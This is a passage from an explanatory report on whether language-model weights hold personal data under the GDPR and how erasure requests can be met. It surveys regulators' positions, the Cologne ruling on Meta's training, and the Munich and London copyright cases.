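Saved notes and cached web pages are stored separately from the model, so once someone finds them, the company can delete them without changing the model.

### What the German regulator heard

Germany's federal data protection authority (BfDI) asked a wider group, among other things, how they respond when a person asks to access, correct or erase their data in a model. The question was part of its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). Two of the authority's staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), presented the results from 30 submissions in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*.

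| Answer on people's rights, especially erasure | Share |
|---|---|
| Act at system level, on inputs and outputs | 76% |
| Can't determine whether a person is affected | 16% |
| Machine unlearning is applicable | 4% |
| Change the law | 4% |

These percentages would fit 25 answers, which would mean that one respondent considered unlearning applicable. The survey is small, and more than half of the submissions came from companies and business associations, which would have to pay for anything more thorough than a filter. The survey therefore can't show what the public or privacy experts in general would accept.

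Filters also had support outside business. One civil-society respondent considered full compliance technically unattainable and wanted companies to do the best they could at system level. Bortnikov and Gosten also report the criticism that filters treat only the symptoms. Respondents said real deletion would mean removing the data from the training collection and training a new model, which many considered too expensive.

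Respondents disagreed more about whether a language model can be anonymous, which would put it outside data protection law. A sixth said it always is, a sixth said it never is, and two thirds wanted to judge each case by the risk of someone extracting personal data. Respondents called that risk real or high in 37 percent of the answers and low in 27 percent. Some of those who called it low believed that only public figures' data would come out, but in the extraction studies GPT-2 reproduced the contact details of private people.

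The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, is similarly cautious about unlearning. In a report on rectification and erasure in AI systems, the EDPB (2025) describes the available techniques as the result of early-stage academic research. It treats rectification and erasure together because correcting a fact in a model means erasing the wrong version and then adding the right one.

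Ireland's regulator seems to put more effort into supervising models before their release. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies voluntarily discuss their plans with the regulator, which can then recommend changes before launch. According to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a quarter of these contacts concern AI, and 79 percent of those concern generative AI.

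The regulator's observations on AI include sections on transparency, the legal basis for processing, the right to object and collecting less data, but no separate section on erasure. This emphasis on prevention makes technical sense, but it does little for people whose details are already in a trained model.

### Is blocking enough?

The best argument for output blocking is that a filter checks the finished answer, wherever the information came from. It can catch a memorized fact, a passage from a web search, a saved note or an invented murder conviction. Unlearning could at best deal with the first. A company can also set up a filter quickly, apply it to every model it hosts, and remove it if it blocks the wrong person. The Norwegian man mainly worries that people in his town might read the story about him, and a filter that reliably caught it would relieve much of that worry.

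One argument against blocking is that the information stays in the weights, so a reworded question, another product or a faulty update may bring it out. A leak of the company's list of people who asked to be forgotten would also embarrass those people. And OpenAI can't block Anna's name in downloaded copies of gpt-oss-20b, nor can Meta and Mistral in downloaded copies of their open models.

For a chatbot that runs only on the company's own computers, blocking could be adequate if it covered every product built on the model and hid only the harmful detail. Whether it would satisfy the GDPR is a separate question. Anna would want new patients to be able to find her practice through ChatGPT without seeing the fraud charge. But OpenAI has described its tool for blocking single details only in connection with public figures. A private person who asks for erasure may instead have their whole name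 blocked. That could be worse for Anna than the original problem, because she is a physiotherapist who depends on new patients finding her.

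## Whether regulators and courts treat model weights as personal data

A person can ask a company to erase their personal data. If a model's weights contain such data, filtering the chatbot's answers does not erase it, and the company needs a legal reason to keep it. If the weights contain no personal data, the person's rights cover only the training data, stored conversations and the chatbot's outputs. The Court of Justice of the European Union had not ruled on whether weights contain personal data when Hamburg's regulator examined the question in 2024.

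### Hamburg's argument

The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that language models store no personal data. This argument covers only the model itself. A chatbot built on a model also has filters, an interface and sometimes a web search, and the authority accepts that the GDPR applies whenever this larger system processes personal data.

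The authority's argument starts with tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text before training. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these pieces identifies anyone, and the model uses the same "M" in other words. During training, it learns that "ller" often follows "Mü" in some contexts, while in others "he" follows, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority concludes that the weights hold patterns of language but no information about a person called Mia Müller.

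The authority then compares tokens with things the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority argues that neither a token nor a numerical relationship between tokens does this. If so, the weights are not personal data, even if it is easy to extract data from them.

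The authority rejects the comparison, made by some people, of weights to an encrypted copy of the training data, which would still be personal data for anyone with the key. Encryption turns each text into exactly one coded text, which the key restores completely, but no key can restore the training texts from a model.

Researchers had already extracted personal details from models, but the authority argues that this doesn't prove the weights are personal data. It says that a model's output can match the training data by coincidence, and that extraction usually takes a deliberate attack, technical expertise and access to the training data to check the results. EU law considers only means of identification that are legal and don't require disproportionate effort. The authority thinks these attacks may fail both tests, partly because bypassing a company's safeguards could be a crime in Germany.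 It adds that the $200 Nasr and colleagues spent on their attack on ChatGPT covered only the queries, not the expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

This has three consequences:

- a company can store a model without processing personal data;
- people can demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model;
- a developer who trains a model unlawfully breaks the law, but another company can still lawfully use the model.

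### Comparing the argument with the experiments

The point about tokens is true but proves little. A word processor stores "Anna Brandt" as codes for letters, and the information is in the arrangement of the codes rather than in any single one. Nolte and colleagues similarly note that JPEG and MP3 files can be personal data even though nobody can read them without software.

The authority also claims that the arrangement inside a model reflects only language. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found contradict this for some famous people. A single neuron can switch off most of a model's recall of one such person, which is close to the targeted link to a person that the authority says a model lacks.

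Such neurons are a poor basis for a general rule, though, because many of the people in that study had no clear entity cell, and Anna almost certainly has none. The legal definition doesn't require one, so a fact spread over thousands of weights can still relate to her if someone can extract it from the model.

Nolte and colleagues also try to prove storage by editing GPT-J so that it names "Macron" instead of "Trump" when asked for the last name of the US president. They argue that the model must store personal data if someone can edit that data. The edit is weaker evidence of storage than the model's correct answer beforehand, because Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at nearly every layer, wherever the fact appears to be stored. After the edit, GPT-J still answered "Trump" to a differently worded question, so the experiment also shows how hard removal is.

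Hamburg is right that weights are not an encrypted copy of the training text, because a model is far too small to hold all of it. But GPT-2 still reproduced private people's contact details. Training is more like heavily compressing a photograph, which loses most of the detail but may leave some faces recognizable. Nolte and colleagues compare it to making a ZIP file, but a ZIP file restores everything.

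The argument about effort deserves more weight, because the law takes effort into account. The authority's warning about coincidences also has support, because Luo and colleagues found that models had probably guessed many of the email addresses they got right. But the authority describes extraction as something researchers have observed in models fine-tuned for particular tasks, although researchers had also extracted text from GPT-2 and GPT-Neo without such fine-tuning.

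Moreover, only a researcher who wants to prove memorization needs the training data. If a patient asks a chatbot about Anna and it correctly mentions the charge, it has disclosed the information, whether or not the patient can trace the source. The law professor Pesch notes in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that users can extract training data from chatbots with prompts as simple as "Who is …". The legal test also includes the means available to the company, which has both the training documents and the weights. The company can calculate, without mounting an attack, how likely the model is to reproduce the newspaper's sentence about Anna.

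Hamburg's conclusion may still be correct for the fraud charge, because only one of Anna's twelve documents mentions it and models rarely memorize text that appears so rarely in their training data. But whether a model has memorized the charge depends on the model and its training, and the company can't settle that question by pointing out that the model works with tokens.

According to HmbBfDI, Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated data. Nolte and colleagues reply that someone can query a model with a person's name and get personal data, which isn't possible with a statistical report. The average income of 100 physiotherapists reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a model trained on documents about each of them might reveal personal details.

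### The European Data Protection Board's test

In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion because national authorities had no common position. The Board adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. National authorities must still assess each model themselves, but the Board expects them to take the utmost account of its reasoning.

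The Board disagrees with Hamburg's starting point. It says personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, which may retain the information even if they look nothing like the original text. Its view also covers inaccurate personal data that someone could infer from the model, so a distorted version of Anna's past would not automatically fall outside the law.

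The Board considers some models personal data because of what they are designed to do. These include a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, and any model designed to provide personal data from its training when someone asks about a particular person. The Board doesn't say whether this includes general chatbots. A company could argue that it designed its chatbot to answer all kinds of questions, but OpenAI has tested how accurately its models answer questions about individuals without searching the web.

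For other models, the Board says an authority can accept that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions must hold for *any* person whose data the developer used in training, and the assessment must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

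Authorities should consider the cost and time needed to identify someone, the available technology, and what else the person attempting it might know. They may ask for less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anyone can download. Because the assessment includes direct access to the model, filtering its answers isn't enough to make the weights anonymous.

The company has to provide evidence that its model is anonymous. The Board's list of evidence covers how the company chose and filtered its training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the evidence doesn't convince the authority, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data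 from the model. This helps Anna, who can't examine the weights herself.

The recovery experiments are therefore relevant to the legal test. Suppose a company releases a model after unlearning seems to have removed a minister's private address. If the address returns when someone rounds the weights to 4 bits, as many users do, the model would be hard to call anonymous.

Few large models trained on the open web are likely to pass the Board's test, since a model fails if even one person's phone number can be extracted from it. Nolte and colleagues read the opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data count as personal data themselves. That may be true in practice, but the Board says only that authorities must decide case by case.

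Pesch points out that the law treats a model as either anonymous or not, although the effort needed to identify someone from it varies. A model from which researchers have extracted personal data could therefore still count as anonymous if identification wasn't reasonably likely. Pesch thinks publicly available general-purpose models are very unlikely to qualify, because researchers keep trying to extract data from them and succeeding.

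### From the model to one person

The Board's test determines whether the GDPR applies to a model. Anna's erasure request depends more narrowly on whether the model holds data about her. A model that can output a minister's home address isn't anonymous, but it may have retained nothing about Anna, a physiotherapist who appears in twelve documents. The company would then have nothing about her to erase from the weights, although it would still have to deal with her documents in its training collection.

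The Board doesn't explain how a company should find out, or what it must do to erase one person from a model, and it doesn't order companies to use machine unlearning. It does mention techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training, but lists them among measures that go beyond what the law requires and that can help a company justify its interest in using the data.

Nolte and colleagues suggest how a company could answer Anna if she asked what the model holds about her. It could try a set of prompts under different conditions, or use prompts that she proposes, and list what comes up consistently. It would have to warn her that the list is incomplete and may include details the model made up. A charge that appears in one answer out of a thousand would probably be left out.

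Nolte and colleagues argue that the law on erasure still applies when compliance is difficult, but they think some providers may not need to remove data from a model if they filter its answers. Pesch disputes providers' claim that removing data from a model is impossible. She says it is usually laborious and can make other people's data easier to extract, so she also thinks filters might be appropriate in individual cases.

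For a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, Hamburg's view and its critics' view could both lead to a filter for Anna. The two views differ much more over models that people can download. Nolte and colleagues point out that if the weights are personal data, anyone subject to the GDPR who uploads, downloads or shares them needs a legal basis. Serious violations can lead to fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. On Hamburg's view, data protection law does not apply to storing the same weights on a server, even though no filter protects Anna there.

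### Models trained unlawfully

If a company trained its model on personal data without a legal basis, an authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase part of the training data. According to the EDPB, if partial erasure isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase all of the training data, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority weighs the seriousness of the violation, the risks to people, the amount of data and the cost of compliance. It can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

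An authority can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. But one successful complaint from Anna would be very unlikely to lead to the deletion of a model that millions of people use. A violation affecting everyone in the training data would be a stronger reason to order deletion.

The Board also considers whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful:

| Situation | Effect on later use |
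|---|---|
| The developer uses a model that still holds personal data | The authority decides case by case; unlawful training can count against the developer's claim to a legitimate interest |
| Another company uses such a model | That company must check whether the developer trained it lawfully, especially if a regulator or court has already found a violation |
| The developer has made the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model itself, but does apply to new personal data that users enter |

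This is stricter than Hamburg's position, under which only the developer is responsible for unlawful training. It also gives developers a reason to claim that their models are anonymous, since later use could then be lawful even if the training was not. The Board warns authorities not to accept such a claim without evidence, and authorities can still penalize the original training.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has required companies to delete models without deciding whether the weights were personal data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, required the company to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without proper parental consent. These orders take away what a company gained by breaking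 the law. They set a precedent for deleting a whole model, but not for removing one person from it. Neither case involved a model similar to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Meta in Cologne

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. At the hearing on 22 May, the court heard from Hamburg's data protection authority, which supervises Meta locally.

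Pesch reports in *AI hot mess* that the authority gave up its 2024 view on language models during this hearing. She relies on matching accounts from two people who attended, one from the plaintiff's side and one independent observer. The official minutes note that the authority made a statement but do not give its content.

Five days later, the authority told Facebook and Instagram users that they could object to future training but not undo past training. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) describes training data as "irrevocably incorporated" into models and says that current technology can't remove its influence. Pesch cites this notice as further support for her report. But the notice doesn't mention the 2024 paper, and it is compatible with either view because data can influence weights without remaining in them as personal data. Her report is credible, but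 it still depends on the two witnesses.

The court refused to stop Meta's training. It didn't have to decide whether the finished weights would be personal data, because the training itself clearly used personal data. After the brief review usual in urgent cases, it found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest. The posts were already public, and users could object or make them private.

The judges observed that an AI system normally consists only of parameters for calculating probabilities and is not an archive of data, but they recognized a legally relevant risk that it would retain personal data and output it. They also thought that information which occurs only once would probably get lost in the mass of training data, which fits the extraction studies fairly well.

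The court admitted that data can be erased from a trained model only to a limited extent, and that this seriously weakens a central right. It was partly reassured by Meta's promise not to use such data in future training, so that the information would in effect fade. The experiments give little reason to rely on this. Further training can weaken what a model has memorized, but researchers have recovered facts that no longer appeared in a model's answers. Meta also releases the weights of many of its Llama models, and its later training won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

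If a patient shared the newspaper report in a public Facebook post, Anna's own objection wouldn't cover it because, as HmbBfDI explains, her objection doesn't extend to posts on other people's accounts. She could ask the patient to object or request deletion of the post. The court acknowledged this gap but decided that the interests of people like her did not outweigh Meta's.

The court also had to deal with the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception applies. Posts by millions of people inevitably contain some. The court drew on a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the Court of Justice applied the ban only once a person had made a request. It reasoned that AI developers, too, might have to act only after someone asks them to remove that person's data. This would make requests like Anna's more important, but it would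 also let a developer wait until training had already put the data into the weights. Pesch objects that the GDPR doesn't allow companies to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. She also criticizes the court for not mentioning that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model.

The decision on Meta's training was preliminary. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly that a full case could end differently, but that the ruling gave other European companies a "green light" for now. In August 2025, another German court rejected a second urgent application against Meta because the applicant had waited too long. According to Pesch, Hamburg's authority had planned urgent proceedings but dropped them after the Cologne ruling for the sake of a consistent European position.

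### France, Britain and California

France's regulator, the CNIL, takes an approach close to the Board's. In guidance from 2025, it tells developers to test whether people can extract personal data from their models, and treats the GDPR as applying to a model unless the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. When someone exercises their rights over a model, the CNIL prefers retraining, but accepts other measures, such as filters, where retraining would be disproportionate. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has also rejected the claim that no generative model contains personal data.

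California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", expressly including AI systems that can output personal information. A Californian company would therefore struggle to use Hamburg's argument about tokens.

Even if model weights count as personal information in California, someone in Anna's position might not have a right to have the charge removed. The state's privacy law excludes much publicly available information, and its right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person making the request. An AI company that copied a newspaper report from the web didn't collect it from Anna.

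### Song lyrics and photographs

Two courts considered what model weights contain in copyright cases in November 2025, and they seem at first to disagree.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich after ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters, because the reproduced passages were too long and complex to be coincidences. It held that this counted as copying, even though the models represented the lyrics as probabilities. The ruling was open to appeal.

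The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. The High Court ruled that the model itself was not an "infringing copy" under British law because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The court later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

The London ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI doesn't contradict *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the study in which an early version of Stable Diffusion produced near-copies of training images. Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability AI had made it, even if it contained no copies, so the two sides weren't arguing about memorized photographs.

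The Munich court's reasoning is more useful for privacy. If probabilities can contain a song under copyright law, it is harder to argue that they can't contain an address under data protection law. But famous lyrics appear on many websites, so the ruling is poor evidence that a model has stored a single report about Anna.

Copyright mainly protects the way someone expresses an idea, while data protection covers information in any wording. If a model links Anna to a fraud charge without reproducing a sentence from the newspaper, the newspaper would have little basis for a copyright claim, but Anna could still have a claim under the GDPR. Weights that contain no copy of a text may still contain personal data that the model learned from it.

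### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Among other changes, it would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organization with no reasonable way to identify the person, even if someone else could. A company that only downloads a model might then argue that it can't identify the people in the training data. The developer would find this harder to argue, since it has the original documents.

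Hamburg's authority opposed this change. Its annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (HmbBfDI, 2026), describes the new definition as too fundamental for a package meant to reduce bureaucracy. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a position on 21 October 2026 that keeps the existing definition. The European Parliament must also agree to any final text.

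The Council would also let companies base AI training on legitimate interest, as the Cologne court and the Board already do in principle. The Commission's proposal included an unconditional right to object, whereas the current Article 21 requires Anna to give reasons relating to her situation. The privacy organization noyb criticized this reliance on objections because people often don't know which companies are using their data. If Anna had never heard of a company, she could hardly object before it trained a model on her data, and objecting afterwards would leave her with the same problem of removing the data from the weights.

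The proposal would also require a developer who finds sensitive data in a training collection or a model to remove it, unless removal took disproportionate effort. In that case, the developer would have to prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Blocking outputs would then be a lawful substitute for erasure in a hosted chatbot, but it would not be enough for weights that anyone can download.

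Anna's fraud charge probably wouldn't come under this rule, because the GDPR deals with criminal offences in a separate article. The Court of Justice has interpreted that article to cover information about criminal proceedings even if they don't end in a conviction. The article allows processing of such information only under official control or where the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Anna could therefore argue that the company should never have trained on the newspaper report, without having to prove that the charge is still in the weights.
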